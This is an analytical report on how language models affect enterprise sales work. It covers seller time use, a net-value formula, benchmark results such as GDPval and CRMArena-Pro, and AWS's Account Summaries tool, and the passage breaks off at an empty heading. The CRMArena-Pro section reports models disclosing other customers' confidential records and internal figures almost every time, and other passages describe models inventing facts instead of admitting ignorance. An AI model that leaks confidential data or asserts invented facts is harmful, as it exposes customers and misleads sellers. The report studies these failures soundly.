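# Large language models in enterprise sales: measured effects on time, cost and revenue

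## How sellers spend their time and how a productivity gain is measured

Enterprise sales means selling to organisations, usually through named sellers, over several meetings and with a negotiated contract at the end. A seller is an employee whose job is to win or expand customer contracts. Much of the work is reading and writing: sellers read what the firm knows about a customer, write up meetings, answer questionnaires and draft proposals. In the last few years, companies have given their sellers large language models, programs that generate text in response to text, to do part of this work. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) puts sales activities of every kind at over 5% of US GDP and 10% of the US workforce. Whether the models make sellers more productive depends largely on whether one measures time, deals or money.

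### One deal, from research to renewal

GitLab, which sells software for developers, publishes its internal handbook, which describes the steps of a deal. The seller first plans for a whole territory, then ranks its customers and writes an account plan for each important one. The seller then does account research, which means finding and reading what is known about a customer before contacting or meeting them. Under GitLab's *Engage & Educate the Customer*, the seller looks for past contact in the customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customers, contacts, meetings and deals, then reads the buyer's LinkedIn profile and company website. The seller uses this research to write a list of questions, a call plan and an agenda.

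After the first meeting, the seller records an opportunity in the CRM system, which is a possible deal with an estimated value, and keeps a running document about it containing an overview, the answers to a fixed set of qualifying questions, and a plan for closing. The opportunity then passes through numbered stages, from discovery and scoping to technical evaluation, proposal, negotiation and signature, and ends as won or lost. Midway through the process described in GitLab's *Facilitate The Opportunity*, the seller needs a commitment from a technical buyer and then another from an economic buyer. Call recordings also accumulate during the process.

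Some customers, especially in the public sector, also send a formal tender (a request for information or for a proposal). GitLab's *Request for Information Process* has the seller check that the CRM system holds an account and an opportunity for the tender. Colleagues then fill in a shared response document, while security questionnaires and legal review follow a separate GitLab process. If the customer signs, the cycle starts again before the contract runs out. GitLab's *Enterprise Sales* suggests that, one quarter before renewal, the seller compare the version the customer bought with the current one to support the new price. It also gives six months to a year as the average length of a strategic deal at a technology company, a delay that makes revenue harder to measure.

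A language model can therefore read or draft something at nearly every step. Microsoft (2024) describes its own product, Copilot for Sales, as being used at the same steps. Before a meeting, it gathers material from emails, earlier meetings and the CRM system. During the meeting, it shows a summary of the opportunity, and afterwards it produces a recap with action items. It can also draft the proposal, but the seller still has to get a budget holder to commit.

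### How much of the week goes to selling

Salesforce's *State of Sales* (2026) reports that sellers spend 40% of an average week selling and 60% on other work. Salesforce, which sells CRM systems, based the figure on an anonymous survey of 4,050 sales professionals in 22 countries, conducted in August and September 2025. The respondents came from commercial survey panels and reported their own time use. Only 1,032 of them were front-line sales reps, and 14% of the whole sample worked in retail, so the survey represents enterprise sellers poorly.

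It is unclear which activities the survey's 40% figure for selling time includes. The text classes prospecting, the search for new customers, as non-selling work. But the chart divides the week into seven activities, the largest of them 22%, so the 40% must include at least one activity besides meeting customers. Salesforce's *State of Sales* (2024) gave 30%, which only adds up if prospecting counts as selling: 12% for meetings in person, 9% for virtual contact and 8% for prospecting, with a point lost to rounding. The two editions may well count different activities as selling, so the higher figure may not mean that selling time rose by a third.

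Microsoft says that sellers spend 68% of their time on non-selling work. The figure appears in Microsoft (2023), an article about the company's own use of its product, in a remark by Cory Newton-Smith, the head of product management for Copilot for Sales. Newton-Smith spoke of "critical but tedious sales tasks", and the article cites no survey, sample or question. Elsewhere the company has written "two-thirds" and "more than 70%". A slide in Microsoft's *Transform sales productivity* gives 70% and lists seven tasks that match the non-selling categories in Salesforce's 2024 survey almost word for word, with "downtime" left out. At least in that version, Microsoft's figure appears to be Salesforce's, so the two should probably not be counted as independent evidence.

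Another 68% figure, easily confused with this one, is a share of salespeople rather than of hours. Futurum's *Reimagining the Sales Process*, a study with Microsoft of over 500 North American salespeople, found that 68% of them thought they would be much more productive without manual data entry.

Two smaller vendors have asked similar questions. Fyxer's *The AI Productivity Trap Sales Industry Briefing* also reports about 40%, from 436 US sales workers, and presents this as agreement with Salesforce. However, Fyxer sells an email assistant, and its 40% covers "sales focused or communications tasks", which includes reading and answering email. SPOTIO's *150+ Sales Statistics for 2026* is more useful here because it separates field reps who sell to businesses (33% of their time) from those who sell to consumers (49%).

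Enterprise sellers seem to spend between a third and two-fifths of their time selling. The firms behind these estimates all sell software meant to reduce the remaining time, so they have a reason to make it look large and wasteful. The 2024 survey classes account research and proposals as "non-selling", though few large contracts would be signed without them.

### What a language model does with customer records

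Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, what comes next. That training doesn't cover a seller's recent call with a particular customer, so the sales tool has to supply this information through retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents or records and giving them to the model along with the question. When a seller asks for a summary of an account, search software finds the account's records and adds them to the request. The model then writes the summary as a continuation of the combined text. According to Microsoft, the material available in Copilot for Sales includes customer emails, account and opportunity data, and meeting history.

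The summary can be wrong because the records are wrong or out of date, even if the model condenses them faithfully. In Futurum's survey, 82% of salespeople said faulty data had led to an embarrassing mistake with a customer, and in Salesforce's 2024 survey only 35% of sales professionals completely trusted the accuracy of their organisation's data. Retrieval can also miss an email that changed the terms, or return records for a different company with a similar name.

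A model can also write statements that no record supports, because it is trained to produce likely text, which may not be true. Suppose a customer's records contain a start date but no renewal date. Account summaries usually give a renewal date and many contracts run for a year, so the model may write a date twelve months after the start, even though this customer signed for three years. The invented date looks the same as one copied from the records, so someone has to check the contract, and the minutes this takes count toward the time spent on the summary.

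### The value of saved time

A single sum puts these pieces together:

**Net value = number of tasks × (time by hand − time with the tool − review time) × hourly cost × share of time reused − cost of the tool**

Time with the tool includes retries and drafts that the seller throws away. Review time is how long a person spends checking and correcting the model's output. Hourly cost is what the employer pays for an hour of the seller's work, including overheads. Reused time is the saved time that the seller spends on other productive work. The rest goes to longer breaks, finishing earlier or working more slowly on something else, which may be good for the seller but doesn't add to the firm's output.

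In a hypothetical example, a seller needs 20 account summaries a month. Each takes 45 minutes by hand. With the tool, each takes 4 minutes to produce and 6 to check, which saves 35 minutes. The monthly saving is 700 minutes, or 11 hours and 40 minutes, worth $700 at $60 an hour. The seller uses half of that time productively, so the gain is $350, or $300 after subtracting the licence, which costs $50 a month.

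The licence fee affects the result far less than the share of saved time that is reused, which hardly anyone measures, and review time, which is easy to leave out. With half the time reused, the tool would cover its fee even if each summary saved only 5 net minutes. If careful checking took 21 minutes instead of 6, the net value would fall by half, to 150 dollars. The tool also has costs beyond the licence. Microsoft reports that divisional leaders in its own sales organisation spent 8 to 10 hours a week promoting the use of Copilot. At the example's 60 dollars an hour, each leader's time costs about 2,000 dollars a month, the net gain from roughly seven sellers.

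The formula values a reused hour at its cost. This convention is debatable in sales, where an extra hour may be worth thousands of dollars if spent with a customer who is about to sign, or nothing if spent calling people who will never buy.

Speeding up one task can save no more than that task's share of the week, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a task fills 10% of the week and a tool cuts the time it takes by 80%, the seller saves 0.10 × 0.80, or 8% of the week, which is a little over three hours out of forty. A vendor's claim about one task therefore has to be multiplied by that task's share of the week to show how much of the week the seller would save.

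In Salesforce's 2024 survey, sellers spent 9% of their week researching prospects, 9% on preparation and planning, 9% on data entry, and 10% on quotes, proposals and approvals. In Salesforce's *The Productivity Gap* (2026), sellers expected AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, to cut research time by 34%. Applied to the 9% share for research, that cut would free about 3% of the week, or 73 minutes of a 40-hour week, but no one has timed the actual saving.

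A tool that halved the time spent on all four of these tasks would free 18.5% of the week, but it could increase selling time by more than half, from 30% to 48.5% of the week, if the seller spent all the freed time selling. This gives vendors some reason for enthusiasm, provided that sellers do spend the freed time with customers and that customers who get more of a seller's time buy more.

### How far to trust a measured gain

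Users' own estimates of the time they save are the weakest evidence in common use. Microsoft reports an average saving of 90 minutes a week, from a November 2023 survey of 133 sellers who used Copilot for Sales at least weekly. People are poor at remembering how long a task took, and worse at guessing how long it would have taken without the tool. The survey also left out anyone who had tried the product and given it up. Such estimates can also vary widely. A pilot participant in Microsoft's 2023 article thought the tool could help sellers recapture 20% to 30% of their time, or 8 to 12 hours of a 40-hour week, compared with 1.5 hours in the survey.

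Comparing heavy users with light users does not have to rely on anyone's memory, because the results can come from the CRM system. But it introduces selection bias, a difference between users and non-users that existed before they had the tool. For example, the most motivated sellers may be the first to try new software. Comparisons between whole teams have the same problem. In Salesforce's 2024 survey, 83% of sales teams with AI had growing revenue, compared with 66% of teams without it. AI may have helped those teams grow, or firms that were already growing may have had the money to buy it.

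A staggered rollout gives a fairer comparison. The firm hands out the tool team by team, and an analyst compares the change in the teams that have it with the change over the same months in the teams still waiting. This removes the effect of constant differences between the teams. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and firms often choose a rollout order that makes this less likely. Microsoft gave Copilot first to specialists who help land some of its largest deals, and it advises customers to pilot the product with their "all-stars". If demand for the largest deals rises that quarter, the analyst would wrongly attribute the resulting gain to the tool.

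Random assignment removes this problem because neither talent nor territory can affect who gets the tool. Comparing the people who were given the tool with those who were not, whether or not they used it, measures the effect of access. If half of the first group never open the program, the effect of access will understate what the tool does for those who do, but it is still the number a firm would want when deciding whether to buy licences for everyone. Sellers can still pass summaries to colleagues in the other group, and a three-month trial will end before most strategic deals have closed.

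That last difficulty is one reason so many studies report something other than revenue. Time savings appear within days and new opportunities within weeks, but revenue comes last, and only from some of those opportunities. A seller's or firm's pipeline is the total of its open opportunities. GitLab expects its enterprise sellers to hold a pipeline 3.5 times as large as their target, so a seller who exactly meets the target from that pipeline has turned about 29% of its recorded value into sales.

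A gain at one level may not carry over to the next. In their study of sales calls, Manzoor and colleagues report the time saved separately from the extra sales, which depend on the firm spending that time on new calls. Similarly, more opportunities may not mean more deals, because a seller or a piece of software can record an opportunity with little effort. A hundred opportunities with a win rate (the share that end in a signed deal) of 20% yield 20 deals, and so do 125 opportunities with a win rate of 16%. Salesforce reports that in four months its AI agents contacted 130,000 neglected leads and created 3,200 opportunities, about one for every 40 leads, but it does not report how many of those opportunities became contracts.

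## Tests of models on sales documents and customer records

A firm can estimate two terms of the net-value formula, time with the tool and review time, before it buys any licences. Researchers give a model a document to write or a question about a customer's records, measure how long it takes, and judge whether the result is good enough to use. They can compare the result with a known answer or an expert's version, which sales teams rarely have in their ordinary work. These tests cannot measure how much of the saved time sellers would reuse.

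### Written work in GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of this kind with 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own past work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. Other people from the same occupation then compared the expert's deliverable with a model's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

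In GDPval, "win rate" means the share of model outputs that graders prefer to the expert's, not the share of deals won. The headline scores count ties as well as wins. The blinding was imperfect because, for example, Grok's outputs sometimes included its name. Agreement between two graders of the same work averaged 71%, with half credit when only one of them called a tie.

The sales jobs are mostly in the wholesale trade sector. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists sales managers, supervisors of non-retail sales workers, order clerks and two kinds of sales representative, one for technical and scientific products and one for other goods. Patwardhan and colleagues chart the results for each occupation, but in the text they report only that the strongest models nearly matched the experts in wholesale trade as a whole.

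The result for any one of these jobs would be weak evidence anyway, because it comes from five public tasks. If a model matched the experts on exactly half of all sales managers' work, it would have a 37.5% chance of scoring 20% or less, or 80% or more, on five random tasks graded pass or fail. Each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which reduces the effect of chance somewhat but does not add any tasks.

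In the 2025 paper, the best model across all the occupations was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues gives roughly 74% for the top model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI wrote the test and sells the top-scoring model on that list, although it had ranked a competitor's model first the year before.

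In 2025 the scores also varied with the format of the deliverable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text results come from different jobs and tasks than the others, so the tasks may explain the gap. The scores therefore don't establish that models write better proposals than emails, even though proposals usually go out as formatted documents and replies to customers as plain text.

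Graders who preferred the expert's work most often did so because the model had not fully followed the instructions. In the later conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found that GPT-5 had left out required content in 5.4% of all its outputs and made factual errors in 2.2%. A tender may contain hundreds of requirements, so an omission could well do more damage than clumsy prose.

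### The cost of trying the model first

A win rate alone doesn't tell a sales manager whether to use the model, because someone has to read each draft to find out whether it is a good one. Suppose a seller asks for a document, reviews it, uses it if it is acceptable, and otherwise writes the whole thing by hand. On average this takes:

**Expected time = model time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × time by hand**

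Assume that a document takes 400 minutes to write by hand, and that the model takes 5 minutes to draft it and the seller takes 100 to review the draft. If the seller accepts half the drafts and writes the other documents by hand, the expected time per document is 5 + 100 + 0.5 × 400, or 305 minutes, which saves only 95 minutes, or 24%. The seller breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 26%, where that rate times 400 equals the 105 minutes spent producing and reviewing a draft. Below that rate, writing every document by hand is faster.

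Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula in their appendix, with similar inputs. Their tasks took 404 minutes by hand on average, according to the people who wrote them. Review took 109 minutes, the time graders needed on first seeing a task. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%, and the expected cost falls from $361 to about $307, or 15%. Using the model saves time if its win rate is above 28%.

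| Model | Win rate | Speed without review | Speed, trying once | Speed, retrying until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that models complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but noted that this figure excludes human oversight. When time for review and rework is included, experts take longer with GPT-4o than without it.

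The last column is calculated as if every new attempt had the same chance of success, so a second attempt is worth making whenever the first one was. But if GPT-5 could do 39% of the tasks every time and the rest never, every retry would fail. Patwardhan and colleagues think their calculation understates the value of retrying, since a professional would correct the request after a bad draft and review the next one faster.

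The calculation is probably also too strict, because it counts a draft as useless unless graders rated it better than the expert's. A seller with a deadline would accept many slightly worse drafts. A second group of experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If sellers rejected only those drafts, they would accept roughly 82% of GPT-5's work, and the saving would rise from 11% to about 54%.

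However, the calculation leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. The experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures, or a little under 2% of all its output, as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer and recommending fraud. The saving on each task is about $54, so if reviewers missed all of these mistakes, an average loss of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the gain. If reviewers caught nine out of ten, the average loss needed to cancel it would be about $30,000 per missed mistake, which is still less than many enterprise contracts are worth.

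Newer models reduce the expected time considerably. With GPT-5.5's 84.9% as the acceptance rate, five minutes of model time and the same review time as before, it falls to about 175 minutes, a saving of 57%. Review would then take up more than 60% of that time. Even if reviewers accepted all of a model's work, the saving would be only 72% unless they learned to check less or faster.

Sellers mostly ask for smaller things than a seven-hour document. In the earlier example, an account summary took 45 minutes to write by hand, compared with 4 minutes for the model to generate and 6 to check, so the break-even acceptance rate was 22%. If careful checking takes 21 minutes, the rate rises to 56%. A model therefore suits a short task only if checking is also short, which is doubtful when the seller has to check every date against the contract.

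### Context that GDPval supplies

GDPval covers the sales work that a person can do alone with a written brief and a folder of files. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that need personal data, a company's proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. They also told contributors not to submit confidential material. Account research has nearly all of the features that rule a task out, since it involves named people, the firm's CRM system and sometimes asking a colleague why the last deal fell through.

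Each request also contains everything needed to do the task, whereas a seller often spends much of their time working out what the customer wants and which records matter. To see how much the full context helped the models, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a number. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions and struggled to work out the missing context. A model with a high GDPval score may therefore write a good account plan from well-chosen documents but a poor one when it has to choose them itself.

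### Finding answers in customer records

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested models inside a CRM system. The researchers work for Salesforce and filled a working copy of its software with an invented company's records, which GPT-4o generated. One version of the company sells to businesses and has 29,101 records, and the other sells to consumers and has 54,569. Professionals with CRM experience tried the system, and two-thirds of them rated the business version realistic or highly realistic.

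The models could look up records with a query language and search text by keyword. The test had 19 types of task, with 100 questions of each type for each version of the company. Some tasks required a calculation from the database, for example using the dates and values of sales opportunities. Others required the model to follow a fixed workflow, check a quote or a sales lead against company policy, or find information in emails, call transcripts and help articles.

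The best model in May 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the business version of the test, it succeeded on 83% of workflow tasks, 58% of database tasks, 41% of policy tasks and 35% of text tasks, for an average of 54.1%. The paper's text gives the average as 57.6%, but that is the database score. The more widely quoted 58% comes from the consumer version. The 35% score is discouraging because the text tasks, which involve reading calls and emails, are the most like account research. That score may be somewhat too low, since the test graded some written answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in other words would lose points.

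Those scores are for questions that contained all the necessary information. When another language model played a user who gave the details bit by bit, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average in the business version fell to 35.1%. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its failed conversations and found that in nine the model had not obtained all the information it needed. The simulated user was at fault in one.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models would refuse to disclose confidential information. The researchers asked for other customers' contact details and orders, internal sales figures, and unpublished rules such as how the company qualifies leads. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to protect confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 24.2% in the single-question business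 test, but its success rate on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

This result matters much more when the model writes directly to customers than when only the seller sees its output, because the seller may have every right to the sales figures. A firm can restrict which records the software retrieves. The test shows that instructing the model to withhold information is a poor substitute for that restriction.

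Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models in this test are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a firm could buy today. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is a more recent test of office work in business software. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for that model and 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran its own version of the test, on which the same two models scored 69% and 60%. The newer model did better on both versions, but the scores differ so much between versions that a buyer needs to know which one a vendor is quoting.

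Microsoft has also tested its own product on customer records. Varadarajan (2025), in *Sales agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes a test with 547 questions about accounts, meetings and pipelines. Some came from sellers who had tried an early version, and the others were variations on those questions. Microsoft's team filled a CRM system with invented records, emails and meeting transcripts, wrote a correct answer to each question, and put the questions to the Sales agent and to ChatGPT with GPT-5. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and people checked a sample of the scores.

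The Sales agent scored higher on average, but Varadarajan writes that ChatGPT's lower scores are largely due to its lack of access to the meeting transcripts. Many of the questions were about what someone had said in a meeting, which ChatGPT could hardly have known. The comparison may still be useful to a firm choosing between the two products as they stood in December 2025, since access to transcripts is part of what the firm would be paying for. But it is weak evidence that Microsoft's system reasons better about the same information. The test also didn't include a seller doing the work by hand, so it can't show whether either product saves time.

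One of the published sample answers shows why answers take time to review. It lists four opportunities for an invented customer in Germany, three valued in euros and one in dollars. The customer may have been quoted one price in dollars, or the record or the model may be wrong. A seller would have to check the CRM system before adding up the four values.

### Answers during a call

Speed matters in a live conversation because the customer is waiting. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), also at Salesforce, built SalesCopilot, which shows the seller answers to the customer's questions during an insurance sales call. It transcribes the call, and a language model (GPT-4o in the test) detects whether the customer has asked about a product. The system then searches a database of 50 products, using both keywords and a query the model writes, and displays an answer of two to four sentences.

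The system took an average of 2.8 seconds to answer each of 20 test questions. Sales representatives who searched the same database by hand took 39.7 seconds, about 14 times as long. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the system would save 1.4 to 1.9 hours a day for a representative who makes 15 to 20 calls with 10 such questions each.

The 2.8 seconds cover detecting the question, searching and writing the answer. They do not include turning speech into text or the 1.5-second pause the system uses to recognise that someone has stopped talking. In a real call the wait would probably be over four seconds, and the seller would then have to read the answer. This would still be much faster than a manual search.

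More seriously, Qiu and colleagues report no measure of whether the answers were correct. A seller who reads out the wrong deductible saves half a minute but misinforms a customer about their insurance, and checking each answer in the database first would mean searching by hand again. The system recognised all 20 questions as questions about products, but the test contained nothing else, so it did not measure how often the system would interrupt with unwanted answers.

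The estimate of hours saved also assumes that every question now leads to a 40-second search. Experienced sellers know many of the answers, and for the rest they can promise to send the details later, which gives them a reason to contact the customer again. An experiment with real calls would be needed to find out whether customers buy more from a seller who answers at once.

### How quickly the scores age

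The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projects are not sales work, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year is a good reason to ignore claims about models' limits based on tests from early 2025. Scores also differ enough between models that a firm may get half the performance it read about if it buys a different one.

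A newer model can still do worse on some tasks. In Artificial Analysis's adapted version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons. It also took about half as many steps per task. A firm should therefore test a new model on its own proposals before replacing the one behind its proposal tool.

Models differ more in factual reliability than their overall scores would indicate. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it does not know, when it cannot answer a question correctly. In September 2026, it reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, it reported 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and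 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test covers general knowledge, so the rates may differ when a model is given a customer's records.

The difference would affect how much time a seller spends reviewing answers. Suppose two models each correctly answer 80 out of 100 questions about a group of customers, and the records don't contain the answers to the other 20. A model that guesses on half of those 20 would give 10 wrong answers among 90, and the seller would have to check all 90 to find them. A model that guesses on 4% of them would give about one wrong answer and leave about 19 questions unanswered. The seller would have to look up those 19, but might reasonably only spot-check the rest.

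## Amazon Web Services: account summaries and account plans

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has its sellers use language models on real customer records, whereas the tests used invented companies. One tool, Account Summaries, summarizes what AWS knows about a customer. Another drafts the yearly account plan, and a third, Account Plan Pulse, scores the finished plan. All three run on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS sells access to language models from Amazon and other developers.

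Nearly every figure about these tools comes from AWS, which wants other firms to buy the same technology. AWS published the figures in posts that explain how customers could build similar tools, and a product marketing manager co-wrote one of the posts. In July 2026, AWS's *Transform your sales organization with Amazon Quick* named the company's own sales organisation as an example user of another product. The figures may be accurate, but AWS chose which ones to publish and gives few details of how it obtained them.

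### How Account Summaries works

A seller can request a summary in the CRM system or receive one through the messaging app Slack before a meeting. According to AWS, the software draws on the customer's support history and use of AWS services, predictions from other machine-learning models, and internal documents such as case studies and product information. It also uses news, public financial filings and industry reports.

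Before any request arrives, the software cuts the documents into pieces of 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 English words, which overlap by 50 tokens so that a passage at a boundary keeps some of its context. A separate model converts each piece into a vector, a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the software converts it into a vector too, finds the pieces with the nearest vectors and filters them by properties such as date or product. Another model then ranks the remaining pieces by relevance to the request, and the best ones go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives.

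The software fetches only records that the seller has permission to see, so confidentiality doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Models followed such instructions badly in Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro test.

A summary opens with the latest news about the customer, followed by an overview of the organisation and its industry. Other sections cover its use of AWS services, open and stalled opportunities, and support cases and feature requests. The last section recommends products and next steps, with citations. Each section has its own prompts, so the model handles less text at once, and the prompts run in parallel to save time. The prompts include instructions to write as an account manager preparing for a meeting, and not to guess or make up statistics.

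AWS tries to prevent invented facts by removing empty fields from the data and including some instructions only when the relevant data exist. This should help with the missing renewal date in the earlier example, since a model is less likely to invent a date if it isn't instructed to give one.

Automated checks then compare the summary with its sources. Some measure how many words and phrases the summary and sources share, or how similar their vectors are. Another flags any number that appears only in the summary. It would catch an invented contract value but miss a real number in the wrong place, such as last year's spending presented as this year's. Measures of shared words are weaker still, because a summary that leaves out a "not" can still match its source almost word for word.

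AWS staff also review sets of summaries, and sellers must check the content before using it. AWS gives no error rate for the finished summaries, so it is hard to tell how carefully sellers need to check them.

### Hours saved per seller

In a post of 24 April 2025, AWS reported that 3,600 sellers had generated over 15,600 summaries since the tool moved to Nova Lite, one of Amazon's own language models. Sellers reported saving an average of 35 minutes per summary. The summaries had a "72% favorability rate", but AWS did not state in the post how many ratings there were or whether the remaining 28% were neutral or negative.

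At 35 minutes each, 15,600 summaries would save 9,100 hours, or about 2.5 hours per seller. Amazon introduced Nova Lite in December 2024, so the count could cover up to 20 weeks. A full-time seller works about 800 hours in that time, so the saving would be 0.3% of working time, or less than 8 minutes a week.

The period may have been shorter, because AWS does not say when it finished the move. By August 2024, sellers had generated more than 100,000 summaries in about a year, or over 8,000 a month. At that rate, they would generate 15,600 in about eight weeks, and the saving would be 0.8% of working time. If the 15,600 summaries cover the full 20 weeks, usage had fallen by more than half, unless the earlier figure also included summaries sent automatically before meetings.

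AWS adds that 1,500 of the sellers made more than four summaries each. The other 2,100 must have made at least one each, so the frequent users averaged at most nine each, or 13,500 in total. Many other sellers made none. Reuters' *AWS lays off hundreds of tech sales staff, The Information reports* (2024) put the sales, marketing and global services division at 60,000 people, not all of them sellers. AWS (2026) says an analytics tool serves "tens of thousands of sellers", which implies at least 20,000.

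| Group | Summaries each | Hours saved each | Share of 20 weeks' work | Share of 8 weeks' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,600 users | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| The 1,500 frequent users, at most | 9 | 5.3 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 20,000 sellers, including non-users | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The share is small because sellers seldom used the tool. A seller who needed a new summary every working day would save 35 minutes out of eight hours, or 7%, but these sellers averaged one every two to five weeks, depending on the period. In an internal survey that AWS described in late 2024, field staff estimated they spent about a third of their time preparing for conversations with customers, which is the work the tool is meant to reduce. Over 20 weeks, that is about 267 hours, of which the summaries saved about 1%.

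Individual users can save far more. A consultant in AWS's professional services group said that the company's chat assistant, Field Advisor, saved 4 to 8 hours per customer by summarising the customer's business objectives. The consultant prepares for about five customer meetings a month, so the saving would be 20 to 40 hours a month, or up to a quarter of the job. But AWS took the quote from its "more active users", and most of them probably don't read five customers' annual reports a month.

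The 35 minutes are the sellers' own estimate, with the usual weaknesses of self-reported figures. AWS does not say whether sellers subtracted the time they spent checking the summary. AWS had already published the figure in August 2024, before the tool used Nova Lite. The total of 9,100 hours therefore combines a newer count of summaries with an older estimate of the time saved.

Over 20 weeks, 9,100 hours is the work of about 11 full-time employees, or fewer than six if sellers put half of the saved time to productive use. The staff AWS describes include product managers, on-call engineers, data and security teams, and people who personally follow up on every piece of negative feedback. They also work on other tools, but their time could easily cost as much as the summaries saved in these months.

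### The fall in inference cost

Inference cost is what a firm pays for computing each time a model produces text. AWS reports that this cost fell by 90% when it moved Account Summaries from a mixture of models to Nova Lite. In 2024 the mixture had included Amazon's Titan and Anthropic's Claude. AWS also states that quality did not suffer, but its post does not compare summaries from before and after the change.

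By a rough calculation, the sums involved are small. modelcompare.dev (2026), a price-comparison site, lists Nova Lite at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.24 per million output tokens. If a summary needs 50,000 input tokens (about 40 retrieved pieces) and 3,000 output tokens, it would cost about 0.4 cents, compared with 3.7 cents before a 90% cut. The bill for all 15,600 summaries would fall from about $580 to $58.

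At $60 an hour, 35 minutes of a seller's time is worth $35, roughly a thousand times the 3 cents saved on computing. A 90% fall in inference cost matters less to the net value than a change of a few seconds in review time, though it could matter more for agents that read far more text or run all day. Newer models are not always cheaper. Amazon's successor model, Nova 2 Lite, costs $0.33 and $2.75 on the same list, so the hypothetical summary would cost 2.5 cents and most of the saving would disappear.

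### More value in new opportunities

In August 2024, Boddu's *AWS empowers sales teams using generative AI solution built on Amazon Bedrock* reported that sellers who used the summaries saw a 4.9% increase in the value of the opportunities they created. The figure covers September 2023 to March 2024, a period that ended more than eight months before Amazon introduced Nova Lite. The April 2025 post repeats the figure beside the results since the change of model, as if Nova Lite had contributed to it.

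AWS does not state in either post what the 4.9% is relative to. It may have compared users with their own earlier results, in which case the figure would include any general growth in demand for cloud services. Or it may have compared them with sellers who did not use the tool, which would introduce selection bias, as in Microsoft's figures for heavy Copilot users. AWS first gave the tool to a small group of early adopters. Sellers with several eager customers also have more reason to request summaries, because they have more meetings to prepare for, and they would create more opportunities even without the summaries.

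AWS could have made a fairer comparison, since it expanded access gradually and already chooses between models using A/B tests, which usually assign users at random. AWS also doesn't say in the posts how many sellers the 4.9% covers, and a few very large opportunities can change an average by that much.

Saved time probably can't explain the whole increase. If sellers spent 40% of the week selling, Salesforce's figure, and used all of the 0.3% to 0.8% of working hours they might have saved in 2023 and 2024 to sell more, their selling time would rise by at most 2%. Better information may have contributed more to the increase. About a third of surveyed sellers said the summaries had improved how they approached a customer, and a seller who learns that a customer is expanding abroad may propose a larger project. Selection bias or chance could also account for the rest.

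Even if the summaries caused the full 4.9%, AWS would not necessarily earn 4.9% more, because an opportunity is not yet a sale. In the system for partner firms, an opportunity's value is an estimate of monthly recurring revenue (AWS, 2025). AWS's own sellers may record opportunities somewhat differently, but they too must estimate the value before the customer buys.

A fall in the win rate from 25% to 23.8% would cancel the gain. Such a decline is plausible because the summaries recommend products to propose. A seller who follows a weak recommendation may record an opportunity in which the customer has little interest. That would raise the total immediately and lower the win rate months later. Customers also usually pay for cloud services as they use them, so one who signs may still spend less than the seller forecast.

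### Drafting account plans

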